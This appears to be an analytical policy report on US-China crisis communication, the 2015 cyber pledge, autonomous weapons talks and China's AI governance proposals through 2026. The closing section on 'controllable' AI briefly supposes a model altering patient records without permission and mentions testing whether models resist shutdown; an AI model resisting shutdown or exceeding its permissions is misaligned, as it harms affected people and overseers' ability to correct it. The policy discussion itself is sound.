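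Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* called this the first meeting of a new group, but China's defence ministry counted it as the fourth. The Pentagon had held a first meeting by video in October 2020. Officials also agreed then that they needed ways to communicate quickly in a crisis, according to a release in Defense-Aerospace (2020). If the Chinese count begins with that meeting, the group has met four times in six years.

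While these officials were talking, China was conducting a large naval exercise. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, writes that more than 100 Chinese navy and coast guard vessels took part in the first half of November, and that analysts saw it as a rehearsal for isolating Taiwan (Ryan, in *Ukraine Diplomacy, Huge Russian Battlefield Losses and China's Quiet Rehearsal*). China did not announce the exercise, and the 2014 memorandum did not require it to. Any private notice to Washington would have stayed confidential, so it would have done little to reassure Taiwan and its neighbours.

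Chinese and American officers then held their annual maritime meeting in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, during the Shenzhen summit. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that they reviewed how their forces had applied the encounter rules over the year and agreed on the topics for 2027. Meetings under the 1998 agreement have taken place twice a year since 2024, a better record than in the agreement's first four years.

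The new memorandum was still unfinished in early December, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*. Kommersant's *SCMP* relays the main account of the delay, which comes from unnamed sources of the South China Morning Post. The sources say Beijing is keen on the agreement, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much it should cover. This reverses the usual pattern, in which Washington asks for crisis channels and complains of Chinese reluctance.

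China's interest may reflect its leaders' growing worry about accidents as their navy operates further from home. They may also want a text that treats American surveillance and support for Taiwan as causes of crises. These motives can't be distinguished from the public evidence, because China did not say in its announcement whether the memorandum would create a hotline, set procedures for existing lines or define which events call for consultation. UDN notes that the harder test will be whether commanders are allowed to use the arrangements during an intercept or an operation near Taiwan.

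### What the 2015 hacking pledge covered

Military hotlines are meant to help prevent clashes that neither government wants, whereas commercial hacking is deliberate and benefits from secrecy. American officials had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing designs, prices and negotiating plans from companies. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with such theft. China denied the charges and withdrew from a joint working group on cyber issues.

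US pressure on China increased in April 2015, when Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that profited from stolen secrets. By late summer, weeks before Xi's state visit, his officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, the party's top security official, to Washington for urgent talks, and Obama and Xi announced the pledge on commercial hacking on 25 September.

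Each government promised not to steal intellectual property by hacking and not to "knowingly support" others who did. Trade secrets and confidential business data were included. But the promise, as Kimmel quotes it, covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The last phrase narrows it considerably:

- Hacking a foreign government or army is allowed, because the pledge concerns commercial advantage.
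- Bribing an employee to copy a design is outside the pledge, because the theft does not involve hacking.
- Private criminals do not put their government in breach unless it knowingly supports them.
- Hacking a company is a breach only if the purpose is to help other businesses.

The distinction reflected the position of the United States, which accepted that states spy on one another for national security but wanted a separate rule against spying for profit. The line is harder to draw in China, where state-owned companies make both civilian and military products. If Chinese military hackers steal a jet engine design from an American manufacturer and a state company uses it in a fighter, China can call the operation ordinary military espionage. If the same company later uses parts of the design in an airliner, it gains a commercial advantage, but that doesn't establish what the hackers intended.

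To show that China had broken the pledge, the United States would have to establish where the attack came from, whether the Chinese government directed or knowingly supported it, and why. Technical evidence can help with the first two. Proving the motive would usually require evidence such as an order to the hackers or a record of the files reaching a competitor. American intelligence agencies might have such evidence but be unable to publish it without exposing a source, and in the test ban talks China had already objected to using foreign intelligence as proof. The two governments created no neutral body to decide disputes. Kimmel calls the pledge "unenforceable" and says that neither government trusts the other to judge intent.

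### Whether the hacking stopped

Intrusions by Chinese groups fell for a time. FireEye, an American security company that investigated break-ins for its customers, reported in 2016 that successful intrusions by these groups had been declining since the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so its figures measured visible activity better than total theft.

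If the pledge were the main cause, the decline in hacking should have begun around September 2015 and affected commercial targets more than governments. It began the year before, which suggests another cause. The American charges against the five officers may have made visible operations more embarrassing. The threat of sanctions explains the pledge better than it explains the earlier decline.

Xi was also reorganising the armed forces, and at the end of 2015 China brought much of the military's cyber work under a new Strategic Support Force. The reorganisation could have interrupted operations, stopped officers from hacking for private customers and shifted responsibility for some commercial targets to the civilian Ministry of State Security. In that case, commercial hacking would fall and then recover as different hackers took over.

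The hackers may also have become better at hiding. A team that breaks into fewer networks but chooses them carefully may steal as much as before while leaving fewer traces. This is difficult to test with detection data, because hiding intrusions lowers the number of known cases just as restraint would, until somebody finds them.

The American findings of 2018 fit the last two explanations better than they fit lasting compliance. In November the US Trade Representative concluded that China's cyber theft was continuing. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and their customers, and said they had worked with the Ministry of State Security. American officials called the hacking a violation of the 2015 pledge. China's Foreign Ministry said the United States had fabricated the accusations and that China did not conduct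 or support the theft of commercial secrets.

The two men never stood trial on the American charges, but their alleged targets are hard to reconcile with purely military or political spying. The pledge and the threat behind it probably contributed to a temporary fall in commercial hacking that also had other causes, and Chinese state hackers probably returned to commercial targets later with more care. Kimmel also describes the agreement as short-lived.

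A clearer rule would have avoided the argument about intent. The 1994 missile agreement had ended the M-11 dispute by basing its limits only on what a missile could physically do. A similar cyber rule would forbid government hackers to break into private companies for any reason. Washington would probably have rejected it, because American agencies also collect intelligence from foreign companies when they think national security requires it. The United States kept its own freedom to spy by making the pledge depend on motive, and China could use the same exception.

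## Autonomous weapons and military AI in multilateral forums

Governments in the international talks on autonomous weapons have not agreed which weapons a rule would cover, whereas the United States and China did agree on the wording of their 2015 hacking pledge. Campaigners define an autonomous weapon as any weapon that selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human action. China has proposed a far narrower definition, and China's critics and defenders argue mostly about this definition.

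The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The parties decide by consensus and add rules for particular weapons in separate protocols. They first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014, and in 2016 they set up an expert group open to any interested government.

### The ban China proposed in 2018

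China's position on lethal autonomous weapons changed twice between December 2016 and April 2018. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) quotes a Chinese paper from December 2016 that supported a binding protocol on the use of these weapons, similar to the existing protocol on blinding lasers in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The next Chinese paper, in April 2018, dropped that support. It defined the weapons narrowly and warned against any "prejudged outcome" that might hold back AI. A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation told the convention's expert group that it wanted to negotiate a protocol against fully autonomous lethal weapons.

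The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, added China to its list of countries that support a ban, which then had 26 names. Wareham (2018), the campaign's coordinator, writes in *Report on Activities* that when campaigners asked the Chinese delegation what the ban would cover, it said it wanted to ban use, but not development or production. On the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

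A ban limited to use has a precedent in the protocol on blinding lasers, which China named as its model. The protocol forbids governments to use or transfer the weapons but not to develop or make them. An army that already owns the weapons can break such a rule on the first day of a war, and other governments have nothing to inspect beforehand.

At the same meeting, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States rejected any negotiations on new law. About two dozen other states, most of them European, saw no need for them. China was therefore the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers that supported even a limited ban.

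### A recallable munition under the five tests

China said in a 2018 paper that a lethal autonomous weapon has five features, which are easiest to understand with an example. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. An operator might send one to search for air-defence radars. Its software, which does not change after launch, picks a radar and attacks it without the operator's approval. The operator watches a video feed and can recall the munition until the last few seconds before impact.

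| Feature | What China's definition requires | Does the munition have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Probably not, because the operator supervises and can step in |
| No possibility of termination | Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, because it attacks only radars |
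| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, because its software is fixed |

The munition clearly has only one of the five features, so it falls outside the definition, although the campaigners would count it as an autonomous weapon. Even without the recall command it would stay outside, because it would still attack only radars and would not learn. A manufacturer could keep almost any weapon outside the definition by adding an off switch or freezing the software.

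The termination test is less clear in combat. If the enemy jams the radio link, the operator can no longer recall the munition. The definition does not specify whether it is enough to design a weapon so that it can be terminated, or whether termination must also work under attack. This omission matters because armies want autonomy partly so that a weapon can keep operating when it loses contact. In its own 2022 paper, China describes the main purpose of autonomy as reducing dependence on people and outside resources.

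### The 2022 division into unacceptable and acceptable weapons

China submitted a broader paper, on regulating military applications of AI, to the convention's review conference in December 2021. It asked countries to put people's well-being first and to observe "national or regional ethical norms" when developing and using such weapons. The Next Web (2021) criticised the paper for not mentioning restrictions on machines that choose and fire on targets by themselves. *Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, describes it as an effort to look like a responsible power. Both criticisms seem fair, since a government could follow ethical norms of its own choosing without changing any weapon. Observers blamed other governments, not China, for the conference's failure. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan,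 the United States and other countries had blocked progress towards binding rules.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposed that governments prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It defines an unacceptable weapon as one with all five features China listed in 2018, in almost the same words. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but people must always control it and be able to suspend it at any time. Its users must also follow the laws of war, which require them to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions.

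China kept the five features in 2022 but used them differently. In 2018 the features defined lethal autonomous weapons, so the recallable munition was not a matter for the expert group. In 2022 they defined only the weapons that governments should ban, and the munition became an acceptable weapon that needs some regulation. The 2022 paper also proposed a legal instrument to "prohibit such weapons systems", without limiting the prohibition to use, and called for more self-restraint in research and development. The call for self-restraint goes slightly beyond what the delegation had told campaigners in 2018.

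The regulation would be weak, however, because countries would choose their own measures for acceptable weapons "based on their own national situation". China proposed exchanging experience, training the people who develop and use the weapons, and giving priority to ethical norms.

The two categories also leave a gap, because the munition fits neither when the enemy jams its radio link. It is not unacceptable, because it still tells radars from other objects and does not learn, but it is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. The paper has no rule for a weapon that escapes human control but lacks one of the five features, and most of the difficult cases will probably be of this kind. If China agreed to a binding rule that people must be able to suspend every autonomous weapon at any time, it would be making a real concession, because it would have to give up munitions that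 keep attacking after they lose contact.

The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. It would ban any that are unpredictable or directly target people, whereas China would ban only those with all five features. If the operator in the example sent the munition after soldiers instead of radars, the Red Cross would ban it, but China would accept it as long as the operator could call it back.

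### Whether the definition costs China anything

Kania argues that a ban on weapons with all five features could be symbolic and implicitly legitimise all others. She suggests that China may want to pressure the United States and other democracies, where public opinion has more influence on the armed forces, while it keeps building its own weapons. She also points out that the Chinese military's 2011 dictionary defines an AI weapon much more broadly, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The munition in the example would meet that definition.

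China would lose very little under its own proposal, because the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks and so make it illegal to use a weapon that kills regardless of its target. Kania also thinks the Chinese military is unlikely to want uncontrollable weapons, because it prioritizes central control and hesitates to give even its own officers much freedom. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, find that China's understanding of how people and machines should share control has "many shades of grey", despite its repeated support for a legal ban.

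The case for the definition is that negotiators cannot control a weapon they have not defined. China's 2022 paper argues that a wider discussion would bring in more disagreements and make any result less likely, because the same technology has civilian and military uses. A reconnaissance drone can fly autonomously without selecting people to kill. China says general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defence and even peaceful uses of the technology. It also wants the expert group to separate weapons aimed at equipment from weapons aimed at people, and defensive systems from offensive ones. These distinctions are sensible because an automatic gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship endangers far fewer civilians than a drone that attacks people in a city.

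China's criteria came partly from ideas that other delegations shared. A United Nations summary of the April 2018 meeting records that delegations discussed a "stop button" and a machine's ability to learn as possible characteristics of these weapons. Because China's text is precise, it is also easy to amend. Negotiators could keep all the features it lists but ban a weapon with any two of them.

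The critics have the better argument about how much the definition would require China to give up. The claim that it is a starting point would be more convincing if China had since relaxed any of the five conditions, but its 2022 paper kept them all. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted that November, does not revisit the definition. It calls the convention "the most appropriate forum" and asks for consensus and a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns.

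The United States and Russia fare worse by the same standard. In 2018 both refused to negotiate even a treaty that would have banned almost nothing they wanted. According to SIPRI, Russia insisted on cutting the expert group's meeting time from ten days in 2018 to seven in 2019, a tactic that leaves other governments less time for talks, whatever definition they prefer.

### Votes in the General Assembly

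Since 2023 the UN General Assembly has voted every year on a resolution about lethal autonomous weapons. The Assembly decides by majority, so a government that dislikes a resolution can't block it and has to show its position.

| Year | For, against, abstaining | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152–4–11 | Abstained | For | Against |
| 2024 | 166–3–15 | Abstained | Neither against nor abstaining | Against |
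| 2025 | 164–6–7 | Abstained | Against | Against |

The 2023 and 2024 totals come from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and its 2024 resolution of the same name. Jiji Press' *国連、「AI兵器」で初の総会決議 議論加速へ、152カ国賛成* (2023) gives the three countries' positions in 2023. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the governments that opposed the 2024 resolution or abstained. The 2025 figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

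In 2024 Ukraine, Poland, India, Israel and the three Baltic states abstained along with China. According to Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, that year's resolution arranged informal talks in New York that would include non-governmental organisations. China's preference for the convention would explain its abstention, because the New York talks moved part of the discussion to the Assembly, where China can be outvoted.

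This explanation fits 2025 less well. That year's resolution asked the convention's own parties to finish their work on a possible instrument "with a view to future negotiations", and China still abstained. It may have objected to the mention of negotiations, or to a majority in New York advising a body that works by consensus. China had told the expert group in 2018 that it wanted to negotiate a protocol, yet it did not vote for a text that pointed towards one.

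China has been more supportive of resolutions on military AI in general, whose demands are more limited. The Netherlands and South Korea proposed one in 2024, and the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Russia was one of the two opponents, according to the United Nations. In 2025 the full Assembly passed a follow-up by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, and arranged informal exchanges in Geneva. China did not oppose or abstain in either vote. The United States voted for the first resolution but against the second, which it said risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path", according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

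The 2025 resolution on human control of AI in nuclear command passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, but China did not, which fits what Xi had agreed with Biden a year earlier.

American policy on autonomous weapons changed much more than Chinese policy between 2023 and 2025. The United States supported the 2023 resolution on these weapons and opposed the 2025 one. Russia opposed all three resolutions in this period. China's abstentions kept it on fair terms with the large majority of developing countries without committing it to a treaty.

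### The 2026 text and the review conference

The expert group had a mandate until the end of 2026 to draft "elements of an instrument", the possible contents of an agreement whose legal status governments had not settled. By August more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The group's chairman told a United Nations preparatory meeting that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. On 5 September the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

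China could have blocked the text but did not. This is evidence of only limited flexibility, because its elements were written "without prejudging" whether any agreement would be binding. A government could accept them in September and still refuse a treaty later.

The convention's parties then met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for their five-yearly review conference. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued jointly with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked them to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. It blamed earlier stalemates on states that had used the consensus rule to block progress.

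The conference ended on the morning of 21 November with a weaker mandate, after a night of argument over a few words. The expert group will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling this a "significant achievement". She acknowledged that the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a resolution on negotiations in the Assembly's disarmament committee the month before.

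About 100 countries had asked for binding rules. The Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents, and diplomats told it that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections. The Ukrainian site LB.ua (2026), citing The Guardian, also says that Russia dragged out the talks and that the United States did not support binding rules.

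Neither outlet describes what China said in Geneva, and nor does Anews. China must at least have accepted the mandate, since the conference decided by consensus. It is harder to tell whether China would have accepted a stronger one, because under the consensus rule a government that prefers weak rules has no need to object when Russia is already doing so. China's 2025 paper had asked for a comprehensive review of how the convention was working. Nakamitsu said procedural disputes had prevented the conference from carrying one out, so the obstruction worked against China's request on at least that point.

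The next two years should provide a better test of China's position, because the group now has to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. China has said since 2016, with an interruption in 2018, that it favours some kind of legal ban, and its delegates will have to say which weapons that ban would cover.

### The summits on responsible military AI

Governments have also discussed military AI outside the United Nations, at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, whose statements are not binding. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed 20 principles. China and the United States did not, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

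Accounts conflict on whether China endorsed the "call to action" at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. Most say it did, but The Straits Times excludes China from the roughly 60 endorsements at both The Hague and Seoul, where the second summit took place in 2024. The article uses one title, "blueprint for action", for the results of both meetings, so the newspaper may have confused them. The accounts agree that China did not endorse the Seoul document and that the United States endorsed the results of both summits before withholding its support in Spain.

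The report does not give China's reasons for staying out of the A Coruña declaration, much of which resembles China's own papers. The declaration affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and called for training, testing and clear chains of command. It also encouraged governments to share information about how they oversee military AI, which China may have liked less, although the text allowed exceptions for national security. China may also have objected to the forum, because it wants the United Nations to lead on military AI and these summits are run by a smaller group of governments.

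Many other countries also declined to sign. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitate. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable that the policies were more concrete than in earlier years. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while rivals move ahead. He said Russia and China were moving very fast. The United States had not signed either, so Chinese officials could make the same argument about it.

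## China's proposals for global AI governance, 2023 to 2026

China has written its own proposals on civilian AI, whereas in the talks on autonomous weapons it has mostly responded to texts that other governments drafted. Between October 2023 and July 2026 it published a set of principles, sponsored a UN resolution, issued several action plans and founded an international organisation in Shanghai. Through these efforts it has called for human control over AI, equal rights to develop it and an end to restrictions on technology, but it has offered other governments very little that they could check.

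### The initiative of October 2023

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The day before, the United States had tightened its controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China. On 23 October, China's UN ambassador sent the text of the initiative to the Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). This made it an official UN document but gave it no legal force.

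The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, asks developers to make AI more explainable and predictable, keep it under human control at all times, and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. It also asks anyone who supplies AI to another country to obey that country's laws.

China asks governments to test AI according to its level of risk, protect personal data, set up ethical reviews and keep the technology away from terrorists and organised criminals. It also asks them not to use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' politics.

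China says "major countries" have a special duty to be prudent with military AI. It opposes "exclusive groups", technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. This wording closely describes the American chip controls, though China does not name the United States. China also calls for assistance to developing countries, but does not specify how much or who should pay.

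These are all recommendations. China set no deadlines, defined no risk levels and named no body to review AI systems. If a Chinese company released a model that ignored its users' instructions, another government could complain that the company had not followed the Initiative but would have no agreed test to prove it.

### Bletchley and the 2024 resolution

Two weeks later, China was one of 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They said developers of such models had a particularly strong responsibility to test them, and they promised to study the risks together. The declaration is more specific about the risks than China's Initiative, but neither document is binding.

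China's record at the later civilian summits is mixed. It attended the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025, it signed the main declaration, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity building by consensus, with American support. Four months earlier, China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. The Chinese resolution is mainly about training, infrastructure and access for developing countries. It also calls for a non-discriminatory business environment, which gives China another argument against export controls. Both resolutions exclude military uses.

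### The plans of 2025 and Xi's speech in 2026

Premier Li Qiang spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, days after Donald Trump published a strategy of light regulation to keep the United States ahead in AI. Li said governments urgently needed a consensus on balancing AI development against its risks, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025). He also warned of an AI "monopoly" and proposed a new international organisation (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). The Action Plan that China published the same day added practical safety measures, including risk testing, sharing threat information and preparing for emergencies, but did not commit China to any of them by a particular date.

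Xi attended the conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026, according to *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026). In his speech (*Full text*, Xi, 2026), he called for open-source technology, human control, respect for different cultures and a larger role for the United Nations. He asked countries to set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* (The Business Times) interprets this as a clear rebuke of American policy.

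Xi's most specific promises were about aid. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars, open AI application centres with six regional organisations, and enable 30 countries to use its weather warning system. Recipients can check these numbers, but the training offer is modest. If China divided the places equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, each would get about seven a year.

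The conference also produced action plans on development and on ethics, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). China's internet regulator published a separate initiative on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

| Document | Developers | Governments | Rich or leading countries | Legal force for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
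| Initiative, 2023 | Keep AI explainable, traceable and under human control | Test by level of risk, protect data, prevent misuse | Be prudent with military AI, drop technology barriers, help poorer countries | None |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Test the most capable models, be open about managing their dangers | Study risks together | Help developing countries build capacity | None |
| UN resolution, 2024 | Very little | Cooperate on skills and infrastructure | Share technology and knowledge | Recommendation only |
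| Action Plan, 2025 | Support open source and common standards | Test, share information about threats, prepare for emergencies | Help with infrastructure and training | None |
| Agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | No direct duties | Pay annual dues, settle disputes by consultation | Voluntary contributions | Binding once in force |

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

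WAICO, the organisation that Li proposed, is now a treaty body based in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) calls WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but Caixin Global (2026) notes that it is outside the UN system.

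Twenty-nine countries signed that day, including Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and 12 Asian ones (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, among them Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 12 August, Wang put the number of founders at 38. No member of the G7 or the European Union had joined.

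The most useful account of the agreement's terms is an opinion article in Kommersant, *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), by Anna Sytnik, a Russian expert who advises on the BRICS group of emerging economies. Each member has one vote in the council, which tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority. If all 38 founders take their seats and vote, 26 can pass a decision and 13 can block one, so China has no veto.

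China has other kinds of influence. It hosts WAICO and holds the official treaty documents. With the council's approval, the organisation can also accept voluntary funding from governments, companies and individuals. Sytnik notes that the agreement does not cap any one donor's share, require a public register of donations or set up a procedure for conflicts of interest. If China provided most of the funding, it could influence WAICO's work without winning a vote.

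WAICO's main functions include harmonising technical standards and making AI systems compatible, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a regional communications body whose members include Russia. This work can matter commercially even if the standards are voluntary. For example, if 30 governments adopted a common test for hospital AI that closely followed Chinese practice, Chinese suppliers would already pass it, while American suppliers would have to pay to adapt their products.

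The agreement does much less for safety. It covers only civilian AI and provides for neither a permanent body of independent scientists nor compulsory arbitration. The duties Sytnik describes concern money and procedure. She mentions no power that would let WAICO inspect a Chinese laboratory or stop a company from training a dangerous model.

China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, Beijing Daily reported. China was the first founder to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The Russian business site Klerk says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but gives the same date for the decree by which Russia accepted it, so the date may apply only to the decree.

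The only detailed report of WAICO's first meeting, held in Beijing in November, is an Iranian one, *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, from Tehran Times. In it, Iranian officials say they proposed a department for AI ethics and asked for affordable access to computing power and models. One of them also condemned American and Israeli military uses of AI. Military disputes evidently still come up at WAICO's meetings, although the organisation is limited to civilian AI.

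### The UN panel and the American refusal

China supported two new United Nations bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but did not create them alone. Both came out of the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, and China endorsed them in its 2025 Action Plan. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the details, which the General Assembly settled in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025.

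The panel has 40 experts, with no more than two from any country. They assess evidence about AI but do not recommend particular policies, much like the UN climate panel. The Dialogue is a forum where governments and others discuss AI, and the resolution set its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can make rules or inspect anyone, and both leave out military AI. China had asked for more in 2023, when it backed UN discussions on an institution "to govern AI".

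The Trump administration opposes the whole approach. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

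Washington prefers smaller coalitions. It launched Pax Silica in late 2025 to keep chip and AI supply chains from depending on China, and the European Union has joined. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO. Sytnik reports that Washington had drafted, but not yet issued, a warning that countries joining the rival Chinese system could lose their place in Pax Silica. If issued, the warning would force some governments to choose between the two.

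The American objection has some merit, because a body of 193 countries is slow and most of its members have no laboratory that could build a dangerous model. But the UN panel only collects evidence, which is far from centralised control. The United States also supported China's capacity-building resolution in 2024, so the disagreement over the UN comes partly from a change in American policy.

### What "secure and controllable" means

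Chinese leaders regularly say that AI must be "secure and controllable". The phrase can refer to preventing AI failures, to political control of what AI produces, or to independence from foreign suppliers. Kimmel warns that an agreement has little value if the two governments define its terms differently.

Suppose a Chinese hospital rents an American AI model over the internet. The model is reliable and never exceeds its instructions, so an engineer would consider it controllable. A censor would not, because the model discusses the Tiananmen crackdown when patients ask. The American company could also cut off access under new export rules, which would worry an official responsible for supply chains. Switching to a censored Chinese model would satisfy the censor and the official, even if the new model sometimes altered patients' records without permission.

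China's documents support all three meanings. In the 2023 Initiative, China asks developers to keep AI under human control, objects to AI that spreads disinformation or threatens a country's "social order", and complains about disrupted supply chains. The phrase alone therefore does not show which risk a Chinese official has in mind.

Xi was more specific in July 2026, when he called for measures to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati writes that this was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She also thinks his distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" may reflect concern about flaws in the design of models. But she doubts that Chinese leaders share the international safety community's main worry that a capable AI might pursue goals its developers did not intend. The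 day before the speech, an essay in the Communist Party's leading theory journal described a wider idea of human control that included preserving human judgement and power.

Xiaomeng Lu, another contributor, sees a modest change in the Chinese position. When Chinese models were well behind the frontier, officials thought they could manage the risks by regulating applications. Now that the models are close to it, Beijing has more reason to discuss the dangers of the models themselves, and more to gain from looking responsible to foreign customers. Lu leaves open whether the motive is strategic or opportunistic, and notes that China's requirements for the underlying models are still light.

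"Controllable" probably now covers AI failures as well as the two older concerns. New rules would be better evidence of this than further speeches. Kendra Schaefer, also writing for DigiChina, expects more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. Testing whether a model resists shutdown or helps people build weapons would indicate that the government takes the engineering problem seriously, while testing mostly for political answers would indicate that it is using "controllable" to mean censored.

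Foreign negotiators can avoid much of this ambiguity by leaving the phrase out. They could instead ask China to agree that developers must be able to shut down an AI agent within a set time, and then discuss how to test that ability.

### Equal participation or more votes

China says it prefers the United Nations because every country should help write the rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar argument at the Shanghai conference, saying AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Some Chinese scholars apply the principle to China as well. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued in May 2026 that AI governance must not become a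 closed club of a few technological powers.

Critics think China wants a forum where more countries will vote with it. Developing countries are a majority in the General Assembly, many of them have close economic ties with China, and most share its dislike of technology restrictions. Schaefer describes WAICO as an attempt to compete with the United States over governance and draw developing countries towards Chinese AI products.

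These explanations are hard to separate because equal voting gives China its advantage. A better test is how China behaves when it disagrees with the majority. Most governments want faster progress towards a treaty on autonomous weapons than China does. China prefers a smaller forum that works by consensus, and has abstained in General Assembly votes on the issue. In the test ban talks, it demanded a higher voting threshold for inspections because it feared being outvoted. Its support for majority rule therefore seems to depend on whether the majority agrees with China.

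WAICO is further evidence that China values the United Nations mostly as a means to an end. When the UN produced only an advisory panel and a discussion forum, China founded its own organisation. It also invited its rivals to join. In October 2026 it invited the European Commission, according to a Brussels news service cited by the Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo. In November its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called on the United States to join (UA.News, *China calls on US to join Waico organization*). China risked little with these invitations, because neither was likely to be accepted.

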